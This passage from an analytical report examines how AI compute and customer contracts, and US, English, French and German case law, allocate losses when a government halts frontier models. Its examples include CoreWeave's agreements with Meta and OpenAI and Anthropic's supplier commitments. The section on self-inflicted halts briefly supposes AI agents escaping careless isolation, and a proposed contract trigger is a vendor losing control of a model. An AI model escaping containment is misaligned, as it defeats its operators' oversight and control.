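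## Contract texts: what AI agreements say about government orders

When the state owes no compensation, the contracts between companies determine which of them bears the loss from a halt. Most of these contracts are private, but the cloud provider CoreWeave has filed two with the US securities regulator. It signed one with Meta in December 2023 and the other with OpenAI in May 2025. Both companies are among its largest customers, and New York law governs both agreements. Each is a master agreement that sets general terms, while separate order forms give the quantities, prices and dates.

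### When the order stops the supplier

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta excuses CoreWeave from liability for any delay or failure due to circumstances beyond its reasonable control, including "acts of government", but gives Meta no matching excuse. Another clause lets CoreWeave suspend the service without liability when a court or government order requires it. CoreWeave must warn Meta as soon as the law allows, so that Meta can go to court first.

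Meta stops owing fees for services it isn't receiving only after an interruption has lasted a set period. It must also wait a set period before it may cancel the whole agreement at no cost and recover its prepaid fees. CoreWeave redacted the length of both periods in the public copy. In an interruption as long as June's, Meta would pay in full throughout if the fee relief starts after 30 days, but would pay for very little of the interruption if it starts after three.

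OpenAI got better terms 17 months later in its *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave. The force majeure clause protects both parties and covers events including "government actions or restrictions". A party can rely on it only if the event was beyond its control, it could not reasonably work around the event, and its negligence did not cause the problem. The party must also notify the other side within 24 hours, limit the damage and keep performing whatever it still can. From the first day, OpenAI owes nothing for services that CoreWeave fails to deliver. After 30 consecutive days, OpenAI may cancel the affected order and recover any unused prepayment.

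CoreWeave also gave up most of its discretion to suspend OpenAI's service. It may suspend service to obey a court or law-enforcement order that expressly requires it, or a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave, and only for as long as necessary. A non-binding request, like the one the White House made to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, would not qualify. During a suspension, CoreWeave must share what it knows and help OpenAI limit the effects. If a court or law-enforcement order caused the suspension, CoreWeave must also help OpenAI challenge the order.

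OpenAI loses this fee relief if its own breach of the agreement was the only cause of the suspension. It has promised to obey the law when it uses the service, so if a regulator cuts off the capacity because OpenAI broke a safety statute, CoreWeave could argue that OpenAI must keep paying. OpenAI would probably keep the relief under an order like June's, which was based on concern about what a model could do.

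### When the order stops the customer

All of this relief applies only if CoreWeave cannot supply computing capacity, but the June letter went to the developer. If Anthropic's two models had been running on CoreWeave's chips under either contract, the chips would have stayed available and the fees would still have been due. OpenAI's force majeure clause expressly excludes "payment obligations", which are most of what OpenAI owes, so it would excuse OpenAI only from smaller duties, such as securing its own part of the system.

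Which company bears the cost of a halt could therefore depend on who receives the order. Suppose OpenAI rents capacity from CoreWeave for $300 million a month and the government wants OpenAI's models offline for two months. If the regulator orders only OpenAI to halt, OpenAI still owes CoreWeave $600 million, though it can use the chips for any work the order allows. If the regulator instead orders CoreWeave to stop supplying OpenAI, OpenAI owes nothing for the two months and can cancel after the first. CoreWeave would then have to cover its rent and loan repayments without that income. Orders to cloud providers are attractive because they are easy to enforce, but they would also shift the loss to the provider and its lenders.

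The order to CoreWeave would have to stop the supply of capacity itself. If it only barred one model from running on the chips, CoreWeave could still offer them for other work, and the agreement requires OpenAI to pay for services that CoreWeave performs even in part.

If a government order halted OpenAI, it could argue that its own inability to operate lets it cancel an order for computing capacity. Its contract allows cancellation when "any failure or delay" caused by a force majeure event lasts 30 days, and the clause covers both parties. But OpenAI would need to identify a duty it had failed to perform, and it never promised to use the chips. The argument would be even weaker for Meta, whose contract covers only CoreWeave's failures.

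The OpenAI agreement also leaves CoreWeave little power to enforce a halt on its own. If OpenAI kept running a banned model, CoreWeave could make OpenAI cover any resulting claims against CoreWeave, but it could not terminate the contract over unlawful use. It also could not cut off the service until it received a binding order itself. A regulator that wants a cloud provider to help enforce a halt on a developer should therefore send orders to both.

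### After a missed payment

OpenAI must warn CoreWeave in writing if it expects to be unable to pay its fees at any time in the next four months. In a long halt, this duty could apply well before OpenAI ran out of money. CoreWeave redacted the passage that follows, which may set out what it can do after such a warning.

Neither customer may withhold fees because it believes CoreWeave owes it money. This makes sense because CoreWeave borrows from lenders who want customer payments to arrive even during a dispute. Meta also may not refuse to let CoreWeave transfer their agreement to an affiliate to finance an order, as long as the affiliate passes Meta's usual supplier checks.

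If Meta stopped paying, CoreWeave could end the agreement after a notice period and demand the fees for the whole remaining term of every order. It could rent the chips to someone else, but would have to deduct whatever it earned from Meta's bill. With three years left at $1 billion a year, for example, Meta would owe $3 billion before any deduction. If CoreWeave found new customers at 70% of the old price, Meta would owe $900 million. After a moratorium on all frontier models, CoreWeave might get only 20% of the old price, and Meta would owe $2.4 billion. The agreement's liability caps don't apply to fees.

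The Meta agreement does not expressly require CoreWeave to look for a replacement customer. The OpenAI agreement requires it to use its best efforts to find one, although it need not accept commercially unreasonable terms. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave isn't trying hard enough, the two companies' chief executives must agree on what CoreWeave should do.

### Minimum spending with Amazon and others

Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is stricter in one respect, because it sets a ten-year spending minimum. According to Mint, which cites the public prospectus, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and pay any shortfall as a "true-up" payment. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, and a government order against Anthropic's models would not be a breach by Amazon.

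The minimum averages $11 billion a year, and how much it would strain Anthropic during a halt depends on when the true-up is due. If Amazon can collect the shortfall only in 2036, Anthropic could use less capacity during a year-long halt and catch up later. If the true-up is annual, Anthropic would have to pay for unused capacity just when its income had dropped. The full agreement may also contain a force majeure clause, but if it resembles CoreWeave's, it won't excuse payments.

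Amazon has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in stages of $5 billion, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. A halt that slowed the building of new capacity could therefore delay the loans.

Anthropic probably had little room to bargain. When it announced the deal in April, it admitted that rapid growth had made its service less reliable at busy times and said it needed capacity within months. A buyer in that position is unlikely to delay a deal over the risk of a government halt, which no American developer had experienced at the time.

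Other suppliers' terms differ mainly in how Anthropic can leave. CNA's account of the September draft prospectus gives the dates for Google and Microsoft and the terms of the Broadcom equipment leases. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), which draws on the later public version, gives the SpaceX terms. SpaceX now owns xAI, which signed the original deal.

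| Supplier | Period | How Anthropic can get out early |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon's material breach |
| Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | Mostly only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Microsoft | November 2026 to May 2033 | A material breach that Microsoft fails to fix |
| Broadcom leases | Long-term | Default only |
| SpaceX | Up to 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

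Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expected in December. At that rate, leaving would cost about $9.3 billion in fees over the 90-day notice period, a small part of the $120.5 billion that the deals could cost by 2029. Anthropic also wouldn't need to show that a government order counts as force majeure, since it can leave for any reason. For a developer worried about halts, a right to leave on short notice is therefore worth more than broad wording about acts of government.

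This flexibility also leaves Anthropic less certain of its capacity, because SpaceX can leave on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in November that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite to happen. He might be less willing during an industry-wide moratorium, but under the contract Anthropic wouldn't need his agreement to leave.

### What vendors promise their customers

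AI vendors write most of their customer contracts themselves, and customers accept them online. Newman and Sawicki (2026) argue in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that vendors can use such terms to settle or sidestep legal questions that lawmakers are still debating. One of those questions is who pays during a government halt.

*Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026), a study from Queen Mary University of London, compared 20 standard contracts for generative AI services offered to customers in the United Kingdom and Europe. The vendors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Chinese and European companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral. The study came out in March, so it covers the terms in use shortly before the June halt.

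*Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), a note by the British law firm Bristows, reports that many vendors can suspend the service when the law requires it, and that many can also end the contract without giving a reason. Their contracts often treat government orders as force majeure, which releases the vendor from providing the service, but the customer usually still has to pay. Bristows concludes that most standard terms put all the risk of such an event on the customer.

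Some vendors also keep a list of the regions they serve and can change it at any time during the contract. If an order barred service to a single country, the vendor could take that country off the list without needing a legal excuse for not performing. Export-control clauses tend to be vague promises by the customer to obey the law. That is odd for an AI service, because the vendor controls access to the model and knows much more than the customer about what it can do.

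The effect on a customer depends on how it pays. A customer that pays per use owes nothing for a model it cannot reach, so in June it would have lost time but no fees. A customer that paid for a year in advance or promised a minimum would get no money back under a clause that keeps fees payable. It might still be able to spend the minimum on the vendor's other models, as many would have done in June.

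Many customers also use a model through another company. Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. A customer that buys Claude this way may have to rely on the cloud company's terms for a refund. It may also wait longer to regain access, as cloud customers did in July. A refund clause should therefore count the days until the customer regains access, not until the government lifts its order.

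Individual users can have trouble even finding the terms that apply to them. Researchers at AIAL, a laboratory that studies AI accountability, compared the terms of six chatbots and found problems with structure or access in all of them. Google's terms for Gemini, for example, pointed to a list of more specific terms that might apply, but the list led back to the same page. Consumers in the United Kingdom and the European Union can challenge unfair terms in court, but business customers have much less protection against such terms.

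A customer who blamed the vendor for a halt would need to show that the vendor had broken a promise in the contract. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* found that only 17% of AI vendors' contracts commit the vendor to complying with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of ordinary contracts for online software. If a regulator withdrew a model because its developer had broken a safety law, most customers would therefore have no simple claim for breach of contract.

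Negotiated contracts did not handle the problem much better as of June. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that terms specific to AI were rare. The search covered only publicly filed agreements, and the results were published about two weeks before the halt. Most parties had probably not considered that a government might switch off a model, so they would have had to rely on general wording about events beyond their control.

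### Clauses that lawyers have proposed since June

The June halt gave lawyers a concrete event to draft for. Bristows and Spencer Fane both advise customers to cover government action against a model in their contracts. Spencer Fane would add export-control orders and government-directed restrictions to the force majeure and suspension clauses and specify the consequences. Bristows would instead keep regulatory changes out of force majeure and divide the cost in a separate clause.

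Bristows' approach seems safer for the customer. If an event counts as force majeure, the vendor is fully excused by default, and the customer has to negotiate for each right it wants to keep. Even without a force majeure clause, no court would order a vendor to serve a model illegally, so under either approach the customer needs the contract to state clearly what the vendor must do instead.

Both firms recommend some form of fee abatement, which lowers or suspends the fee while the customer gets less than it paid for. Bristows suggests a reduction if the service falls back to a less capable model, similar to the credits cloud customers get for outages. It also suggests letting customers leave without penalty if access to the most advanced models was central to the deal. The vendor would have to give proper notice, try to overcome the disruption and resume the service quickly.

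Spencer Fane's lawyers put more weight on preparation. They want vendors to help customers move to another model, and both sides to write and test the plan in advance, including a target time for getting the customer's systems working again. They would let customers that have promised to buy from only one vendor use a competitor's model during the disruption. They also suggest tolling, which pauses the customer's own deadlines. A software firm that owed its client a product built on Fable 5 could use the extra time only if its contract with the client also allowed it, so each company in the chain would need the same clause.

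They would also vary the remedy with the seriousness of the trigger. The triggers they suggest are a government safety finding, a mandatory restriction on what the model can do, and an admission by the vendor that it has lost control of a model. A finding might entitle the customer to an explanation, a restriction might lower the price, and an admission might let the customer end the contract immediately. They leave the parties to match remedies to triggers.

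A clause about restrictions would have mattered after the June halt as well as during it. A customer whose coding work suffered under Fable 5's new classifier would have no claim under a clause that covers only a complete loss of service. Spencer Fane's lawyers therefore advise the parties to decide in advance whether a change the government demands is a material change to the service. They also want the contract to specify who pays for government-imposed safeguards and to require renegotiation if new federal rules significantly affect the model's cost or availability.

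The notice proposal is harder to put into practice. The vendor would promise that its models are not subject to any pending BIS export-control directive, and would have to tell customers promptly if that changed. Customers depend on the contract for this notice because neither Executive Order 14409 nor Lutnick's letter lifting the controls requires anyone to inform them.

In June such a promise would have achieved very little, because Anthropic announced the order publicly the same evening. Customers would have gained more from hearing about the talks that preceded it, but no directive existed then, so Anthropic could have kept the promise without disclosing them. A broader duty to disclose informal requests would help customers, but vendors would resist it. They could not easily tell thousands of customers about confidential national security talks, and a warning about a flaw in the safeguards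 might alert attackers before the vendor had fixed it.

Both firms advise companies that negotiate such contracts, so they gain when clients decide old contracts need rewriting. According to Bristows, vendors will change their terms only when a deal is large or strategically important. Smaller customers will probably have to accept the standard terms and protect themselves by making sure they can switch models quickly.

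If many large customers won fee abatement clauses, developers would bear more of the loss from a halt. Under today's standard terms, customers with fixed commitments keep paying during a halt, which helps the developer pay its own suppliers. Fee abatement would take away that income while the developer's minimum payments to Amazon and Google continued. Developers could ask their suppliers for matching relief, such as a lower minimum for each month a government order keeps their models offline. Cloud providers and their lenders would probably resist, because they rely on those minimums to pay for the chips and buildings.

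### The June halt under a weak and a stronger clause

A weak clause of the kind Bristows describes might excuse the vendor from responsibility for interruptions caused by events beyond its control, including government action, and still require the customer to pay its fees.

A stronger clause could combine the two firms' proposals, here with illustrative figures. If a government order or request makes a named model unavailable or much less useful, the vendor must tell the customer within 24 hours and help it move its work to another model. The fee falls by 40% while the customer uses the vendor's next best model. The customer may use a competitor's model despite any promise of exclusivity, and may leave without penalty after 15 days.

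Under the weak clause, a company that had committed to pay $90,000 a month for Fable 5, or $3,000 a day, would have owed the full $54,000 for the 18-day halt. Whether it could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime would have depended on the rest of its contract. Under the stronger clause, it would have moved to Opus 4.8 with the vendor's help and paid $32,400, saving $21,600.

The right to leave would have arisen on 27 June, the day after Lutnick let Mythos 5 partly return and a few days before Fable 5 came back. The customer would have had to choose without knowing how soon the halt would end, and FutureSearch's forecast of a return around 22 July might have led it to leave too early. A 30-day threshold like the one in OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave would have avoided that mistake, but it would also have bound the customer for longer if the halt had lasted until winter.

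Another part of OpenAI's agreement allows CoreWeave to suspend service only as long as necessary to comply with a binding demand. Similar wording in Anthropic's customer contracts could have helped American customers. Anthropic could easily have justified cutting them off on 12 June, but that justification would have weakened with each week that it failed to find a way to check nationality.

The choice of clause would matter much more in a year-long halt. The company in the example would owe $1.08 million under the weak clause but could end the contract after about two weeks under the stronger one.

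### Gaps in the public record

CoreWeave has not made public some of the terms a court would need most. In the Meta agreement, these include the waiting periods before any relief starts. In the OpenAI agreement, they include what OpenAI owes if CoreWeave terminates over unpaid fees. Customers can influence what the public sees, because CoreWeave promised not to file the terms of the OpenAI agreement without OpenAI's consent, which OpenAI could not unreasonably withhold.

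The order forms are an even bigger gap, because in both agreements an order form overrides the master agreement where the two conflict. CoreWeave and OpenAI could have agreed in an order form that fees stop if the government halts OpenAI's models, or that fees continue regardless, and readers of the master agreement would not know. Companies can also change their obligations through side letters, short separate agreements they seldom publish.

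Other contracts are not filed with the regulator. In July, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, noted that a deal between CoreWeave and Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings. Its terms may resemble those that Meta or OpenAI got, but those contracts predate the June halt, and both sides may since have bargained harder over government orders. The version of Anthropic's prospectus filed on 26 October was also incomplete, omitting the total of its commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

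The parties can also rewrite a contract. Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended their agreements several times between May and October, and over roughly that period the planned monthly payment rose from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion. If both agreed, they could cut the payments just as quickly in a halt.

Amazon might prefer postponing a true-up to pushing Anthropic towards bankruptcy, because it has invested $13 billion in the company and holds $6.2 billion of notes that it can convert into shares. CoreWeave would find it harder to be flexible, because its lenders would normally expect a say in any major change to a contract pledged to them. Broadcom's guarantee would cost it money if Anthropic defaulted. Suppliers with the same contract wording could therefore treat a halted developer quite differently, depending on how much of it they own and how much they have borrowed.

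## Court decisions: when a government order excuses performance

No court has yet decided whether a halt excuses an AI company from a contract, so lawyers have to argue from other disputes, including ones over a roller rink, a painting, military radios and coal. Judges in those disputes usually excused a party when an order stopped it from doing what it had promised, but rarely when it could still perform and no longer gained much from doing so.

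### How judges read a force majeure clause

A judge first decides whether the force majeure clause covers the event. New York courts read these clauses narrowly, and New York law governs both of CoreWeave's published agreements. In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987), Kel Kim had leased an empty supermarket for a roller rink and promised to carry $1 million of liability insurance. Its insurer declined to renew during a crisis in the insurance market, and for months nobody would sell it more than half that cover. The lease excused delays caused by labour disputes, government restrictions, war and "other similar causes". The New York Court of Appeals held that the listed events concerned the daily running of a business, while the insurance protected the landlord. The catch-all words therefore didn't cover the failure to get insurance, and Kel Kim lost the lease.

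A clause that names government orders passes this test easily. The outcome is less certain if the clause lists only disasters and wars and then adds a catch-all. In the Second Circuit's *JN Contemporary Art LLC v. Phillips Auctioneers LLC* (2022), the auction house Phillips had guaranteed a dealer at least $5 million for a painting to be sold in New York in May 2020. It cancelled after the governor's pandemic orders made the auction illegal. The clause covered circumstances beyond the parties' control, "including, without limitation" fires, strikes, wars and terrorist attacks, but did not mention government orders. The court excused Phillips anyway, because the pandemic and the shutdown disrupted society on the same scale as the listed events. A letter about two models from one developer disrupts far less, so a vendor with similar wording would have a weaker case than Phillips had. An industry-wide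 moratorium would be a closer match.

The event must also have caused the failure to perform. Mayer Brown's *An Act of God, or Another Failing Restaurant?* (2020) analyses *In re Hitz Restaurant Group*, in which a Chicago restaurant stopped paying rent after the governor of Illinois banned indoor dining. The landlord argued that the ban did not prevent the restaurant from sending a cheque, and that the lease did not accept lack of money as an excuse. The bankruptcy judge rejected both arguments because the clause covered obligations that a government order "hindered", and the ban had plainly hindered the payment of rent. But takeaway food was still legal, and the judge estimated that it accounted for about a quarter of the restaurant's use of the premises. The judge therefore ordered the restaurant to pay 25% of the rent for April, May and June.

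The restaurant had been behind on its rent for months before the pandemic. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that the landlord never argued that poor business was the true cause of the missed payments, which may have been its best argument. A developer that was already short of cash when a halt began should expect its suppliers to argue that the shortage, rather than the halt, caused it to miss payments.

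A party must also show that the event was outside its control, which is harder when the government asks instead of ordering. *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals decision, concerned airliners delivered late during the Vietnam War. Officials had pressed the aircraft industry to fill military orders first, and told firms that anyone who resisted would get a formal directive. The trial judge instructed the jury that putting military orders first excused the delays only if a formal directive required it. The appeals court reversed, because judges had long accepted "fundamentally coercive acts of Government, whatever their form" as an excuse.

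An export case from 1993 is closer to what happened in June. An American manufacturer sold radios to Iran through a Swedish distributor until customs officials detained a shipment worth $663,869. Officials considered moving the radio onto the strict list for military goods. After more than six months of talks, the manufacturer agreed to "voluntarily withdraw" from the Iranian market, and the government left the radio off the list. The distributor sued over five unfilled orders, arguing that the manufacturer had chosen to withdraw. In *Harriscom Svenska, AB v. Harris Corp*, Cardamone (1993) ruled for the manufacturer and called a determined government bureaucracy "an irresistible force".

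These two decisions help a company that gives in to pressure. A judge who followed the radio case could treat OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's new safeguards as compelled. But the company would have to prove that there was a threat behind the request, and most of that evidence is in private phone calls. The parties can also agree on a stricter test, as CoreWeave and OpenAI did when they limited suspensions to binding demands.

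Finally, the party must give notice and try to limit the loss. Many clauses make prompt notice a condition of relief, so a party that meets every other requirement can still lose if it gives notice too late. Faegre Drinker's *US-Iran Conflict* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies with disrupted supply chains, recommends following the contract's procedure strictly and recording every step taken to reduce the damage. A buyer's earlier statements can also weaken its case. Eastern had told its shareholders and the government for years that the war was delaying its planes, and the appeals court thought a jury could hold this against it when it later blamed the manufacturer. A customer that publicly blamed the Commerce Department in June could face the same problem if it sued Anthropic.

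A party must make a genuine effort to limit the loss, but the effort need not be extraordinary, and the party need not supply something it never promised. The art dealer wanted Phillips to sell the painting online or at a later date, and Phillips did hold its sale remotely that July. The Second Circuit held that Phillips had promised only the May auction. By the same reasoning, a vendor that promised only Fable 5 would not have had to offer Opus 4.8, although offering it would have been an easy way to show good faith.

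### When the contract has no clause

American judges then often turn to the Restatement, which isn't binding by itself. Section 261 excuses a party if an event makes its performance impracticable through no fault of its own and both sides had assumed when they signed that no such event would happen. The party isn't excused if the contract or the circumstances show that it took on the risk.

Section 264 makes the test easier to meet when the event is a government order, because courts treat both sides as having assumed there would be no such order. A party seeking to be excused must still show that obeying the order made performance impracticable and that it was not at fault. Reed Smith's *Governmental regulations or orders* (2020) reads the section as covering parties who had little or no reason to expect a change in the law.

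Section 265 covers frustration of purpose, which requires that an event substantially frustrate the party's principal purpose, again without its fault and contrary to an assumption both parties shared. Seyfarth's lawyers cite section 269, the rule on temporary obstacles, under which either excuse normally lasts only as long as the obstacle.

When section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code excuses a seller of goods, it also imposes two duties. A seller who can still supply part of what it promised must divide this fairly among its customers, and it must promptly tell them about any delay or shortfall. The code also protects sellers who obey an invalid order, but that protection may not cover AI vendors, since they probably sell a service. However, the judges in *Eastern* found the same principle in the general law, under which a party is not liable merely because the order it obeyed was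 technically defective. A customer would therefore gain little by proving that using a model is not an export and that the June letter was unlawful.

Posner (1986), in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.*, explains these rules as an attempt by judges to supply the term the parties would have agreed on if they had thought about the event. That usually means placing the risk on whoever could prevent or absorb it more cheaply. In his example, a farmer's promised crop dies of blight. The law excuses the farmer because he already had every reason to prevent the blight and the grain elevator that bought the crop has other suppliers.

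In AI disputes, the side this theory favours depends on the type of halt. A developer is best placed to prevent a halt over its own safety failures. A cloud provider with many customers may be better placed to absorb a halt that affects only one of them, since it can rent the chips to someone else. Neither could easily absorb a moratorium on every frontier model.

### England, France and Germany

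English courts apply one doctrine, frustration, when performance becomes impossible or illegal or when a contract loses its purpose. Frustration ends the contract immediately and permanently, so judges apply it sparingly. In *Metropolitan Water Board v. Dick, Kerr* (1918), contractors had agreed in July 1914 to build a reservoir within six years. In 1916 the Ministry of Munitions ordered them to stop and had their equipment dispersed and sold. The contract allowed extra time for delays of any kind, but the House of Lords held that this clause was not meant to cover an interruption of this length and kind, and that the contract was over. Chest of Books' *Governmental Order Forbidding Performance*, a passage from an old treatise, explains that the contractor in such a case did not have to gamble on assembling new equipment after the war and resuming at some unknown date.

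The European Medicines Agency had a 25-year lease in London's Canary Wharf when the EU moved it to Amsterdam because of Brexit. The building was still available, and about £500 million of rent remained to be paid. In *Canary Wharf v. European Medicines Agency* (2019), the High Court refused to end the lease, partly because the agency could sublet the space or transfer the lease to another tenant. The judge accepted that the parties could not reasonably have foreseen Brexit when they made their agreement in 2011, but did not consider that enough to end the lease.

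The UK Supreme Court narrowed the duty to work around an obstacle in *RTI v. MUR Shipping* (2024). MUR had agreed to carry bauxite for RTI, which was to pay in US dollars. When American sanctions on RTI's parent company threatened to delay those payments, MUR suspended shipments. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any conversion costs. The force majeure clause excused MUR only if reasonable endeavours could not overcome the problem, but the court held that MUR did not have to accept performance that differed from what the contract required. A developer subject to a halt could cite this case if a customer proposed running the model on the customer's own servers instead.

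In France, force majeure requires an event that the party could not control, could not reasonably have foreseen and cannot avoid by appropriate measures. It does not excuse a duty to pay money, and in 2022 the highest civil court made shopkeepers pay their rent for the lockdowns. Since 2016, however, the French Civil Code has let a party ask for renegotiation when an unforeseeable change makes a contract excessively costly, and a judge can revise or end the contract if the talks fail. Parties can exclude this rule, and large companies often do. German judges can also adjust a contract when the circumstances both sides relied on have changed seriously. In January 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to a retailer whose shop the authorities had closed for a month. It rejected a lower court's decision to halve the rent and told judges to weigh all the facts, including any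 state aid the tenant received. A developer with German computing contracts might therefore get a discount that an American judge would refuse.

### A customer sues the developer

Suppose a tax-software firm pays $1.2 million for a year's access to one named model. The government orders the model offline for two months, and the firm loses $3 million in sales and sues the developer for that amount.

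If the clause lists government orders, the developer meets the first test. The order made the service illegal, so causation is easy to show. The developer did not choose the halt, told customers the same evening, and offered an older model, so the firm would almost certainly lose its claim for the $3 million. Even without a clause, the firm would probably lose, because section 264 was written for orders that forbid what a party has promised to do.

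An excuse protects the developer from damages but doesn't normally entitle it to payment for a service it did not provide. Under the Restatement, the other side may withhold its own performance in such a case, and it can end the contract if the failure is serious enough. Unless the contract keeps fees payable, as many vendors' standard terms do, the firm could claim back about $200,000 for the two months.

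The vendor's promise might also cover more than one model. Chest of Books' *Discharge By Impossibility Of Performance Part 2* describes an old rule that a party with two ways of performing must use the second if the first becomes impossible. Under that rule, a vendor that sold access to "its most capable available model" would have to keep serving the customer with an older model while that model was still legal.

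That rule is more of a problem for the software firm when its own clients sue. It promised them working tax software without specifying a model, and other vendors' models are still on sale. Unless it can show that no replacement would have worked in time, the halt is a poor excuse. So the company at the top of a supply chain may escape liability while one further down, which the order didn't name, has to pay.

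A developer that defied the order and kept serving a banned model would be in a worse position than either of them, because it would risk prosecution and might not be able to collect on its invoices. The first of the two treatise passages mentions wartime builders in Britain who carried on without a required licence and then could not collect the agreed price.

### The developer refuses to pay for reserved computing

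Now suppose that the developer has reserved chips for three years at $100 million a month to serve a new model. Regulators block the model's release for the first year, and the developer stops paying the cloud provider. This case is harder because the developer promised the provider payment, and the order doesn't forbid it to pay.

If the force majeure clause excludes payments, as OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave does, the developer can't use it to avoid paying. Otherwise the result depends on the wording, and the coal case shows how a judge might read it. An Indiana electricity company had agreed in 1978 to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years. The price rose from $24 to $44 a ton while electricity from neighbouring companies became cheaper. The state commission told the company to buy the cheaper electricity where it could, and the company could not expect to recover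 the cost of the coal from its customers. The company stopped taking deliveries, relying on a clause covering government orders that "wholly or partly prevent" use of the coal.

A jury awarded the mine $181 million, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. Posner reasoned that the company could still burn the coal and that the orders only stopped it from passing the cost of a bad bargain on to its customers. A buyer who agrees to a fixed price and quantity accepts the risk that the deal will turn out badly. In 1982, an Illinois trial court had rejected a similar defence from a gas company that cited a state commission's order to escape a purchase contract (the opinion is on Case.law).

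The developer's best reply also comes from Posner's opinion, where he wrote that if the commission had closed a power plant over a safety or pollution hazard, it would have been a true case of force majeure. A government's refusal to allow the release of an unsafe model looks somewhat like that. But a closed plant could not have burned the coal, whereas the developer can still use the chips for other work. The coal clause also expressly covered orders that interfered with the buyer's use of the coal, and the published AI agreements give the buyer no such protection for its use of computing capacity.

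An order that physically stopped the chips from running would be different. *Coal Contract Obligations* (1993) considers power companies that might have to shut generating units for long periods to install equipment required by new acid-rain rules, which would leave them unable to burn the coal they had agreed to buy. If a law made data centres close for months to install secure hardware, the chips would be unusable for any purpose, and a clause like the Indiana company's would probably apply. If the provider had to close the data centre, the provider would be the party failing to perform.

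The developer might get partial relief under a looser clause that excuses any obligation a government order "hinders" and does not exclude payments. A judge who followed *Hitz* and valued the chips' remaining uses at 25% of the monthly bill would cut it to $25 million, saving the developer $900 million over the year. But *Hitz* is one bankruptcy judge's reading of an Illinois lease, and the landlord argued its case badly. Mayer Brown told property owners how to avoid the same result, for instance by excusing only "non-monetary obligations", and cloud providers and their lenders can easily do the same.

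Impracticability helps buyers even less. Section 2-615 mentions only sellers, and as Posner explains, a buyer usually only has to pay, which hardly ever becomes impracticable in the legal sense. New York courts don't excuse a party even if performing would bankrupt it.

The developer would therefore have to argue that the halt destroyed the purpose of the contract. *The Gap Inc. v. Ponte Gadea New York LLC*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in 2021, shows how much it would need to prove. The clothing chain Gap had leased two shops in Manhattan until January 2021. New York State closed non-essential shops from 22 March to 8 June 2020, and Gap stopped paying rent from April. It argued that it had rented the space for first-class retail in a busy district and that the crowds had gone.

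The judge ruled for the landlord. Gap had offered kerbside pickup at the shops, kept goods there and reopened other stores in the city, so the lease had become less profitable but still had a purpose. The decision cites two cases that tenants had won. In one, the tenant could not use its premises as a restaurant for nearly three years because the town had not finished a sewer. In the other, the office's occupancy certificate allowed only residential use, and the landlord refused to correct it.

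An appeals court again rejected Gap's arguments in a 2022 case summarised by New York Appellate Digest (2022), holding that temporary limits on in-person business do not amount to frustration. Another judge had reasoned that four months of closure did not defeat the purpose of a five-year lease. The developer has a better argument on duration, since it would lose one year in three. But unlike those tenants, it could use what it had rented in other ways throughout that year.

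A halted developer could also rely on the coronation case. Posner explains that the owner of the rooms could let them again at the same high price for the new date, so nobody would have expected the renter to insure the owner against a postponement. A cloud provider could likewise rent the chips to one of the developer's rivals. But a take-or-pay term exists to put this risk on the buyer, and Posner adds that the excuse doctrines have no role once a contract expressly assigns a risk. The developer would have its best chance if the contract allowed it to use the chips only to serve the banned model and did not let it resell the capacity, and if the halt lasted most of the term.

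If the developer lost in court, it might owe a larger share of the contract's value than the Indiana company did. The coal contract was worth about $1 billion over its life, but the verdict was $181 million, partly because the mine saved the expense of digging the remaining coal. A cloud provider has already bought the chips and would save little by leaving them idle, so its damages would be closer to the full price, minus whatever it earned by renting the chips to others.

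### Halts that a firm brings on itself

Both excuse doctrines require that the party was not at fault, and many clauses require this too. Under the older treatise rule, a party whose own act made performance impossible has no excuse. A developer that skipped a required test, hid an incident or isolated its agents so carelessly that they escaped would have little protection if regulators shut it down as a result.

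The June order is a less clear case. A customer could argue that the hole in Fable 5's safeguards led to the order. Anthropic could point to its tests of other models and its work with federal staff to test the safeguards. Judges would probably require evidence of negligence, because otherwise the government could remove a firm's excuse simply by criticising its product.

A party can also be at fault after the order is issued. The June letter required a licence, and a developer that never applied for one, or took months over a simple fix, would gradually become responsible for the delay. In the radio case, the distributor complained that the manufacturer had not applied for a permit under a later regulation. An order also does not excuse delays it did not cause. In *Eastern*, the manufacturer could be excused only for lateness caused by government priorities, and the airline blamed much of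 the lateness on bad management. If a developer's service was already failing at busy times before a halt, its customers could still claim for the same kind of failure once the model returned.

English law is stricter than American law about a firm's choices among customers. In a case the Court of Appeal decided in 1990, a company had agreed to carry a drilling rig on one of two barges. One barge sank, and the company used the other for different customers. The court held that this decision, and not the sinking, had prevented the company from performing, so the contract was not frustrated. If the government let a developer serve a limited number of organisations, as it did when Mythos 5 returned, an English customer left off the list could likewise argue that the developer's choice had prevented performance, unless officials had picked the names. Under the American code for goods, a seller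 is expected to divide what it has among its customers and stays excused if it does so fairly.

### Halts that a firm could see coming

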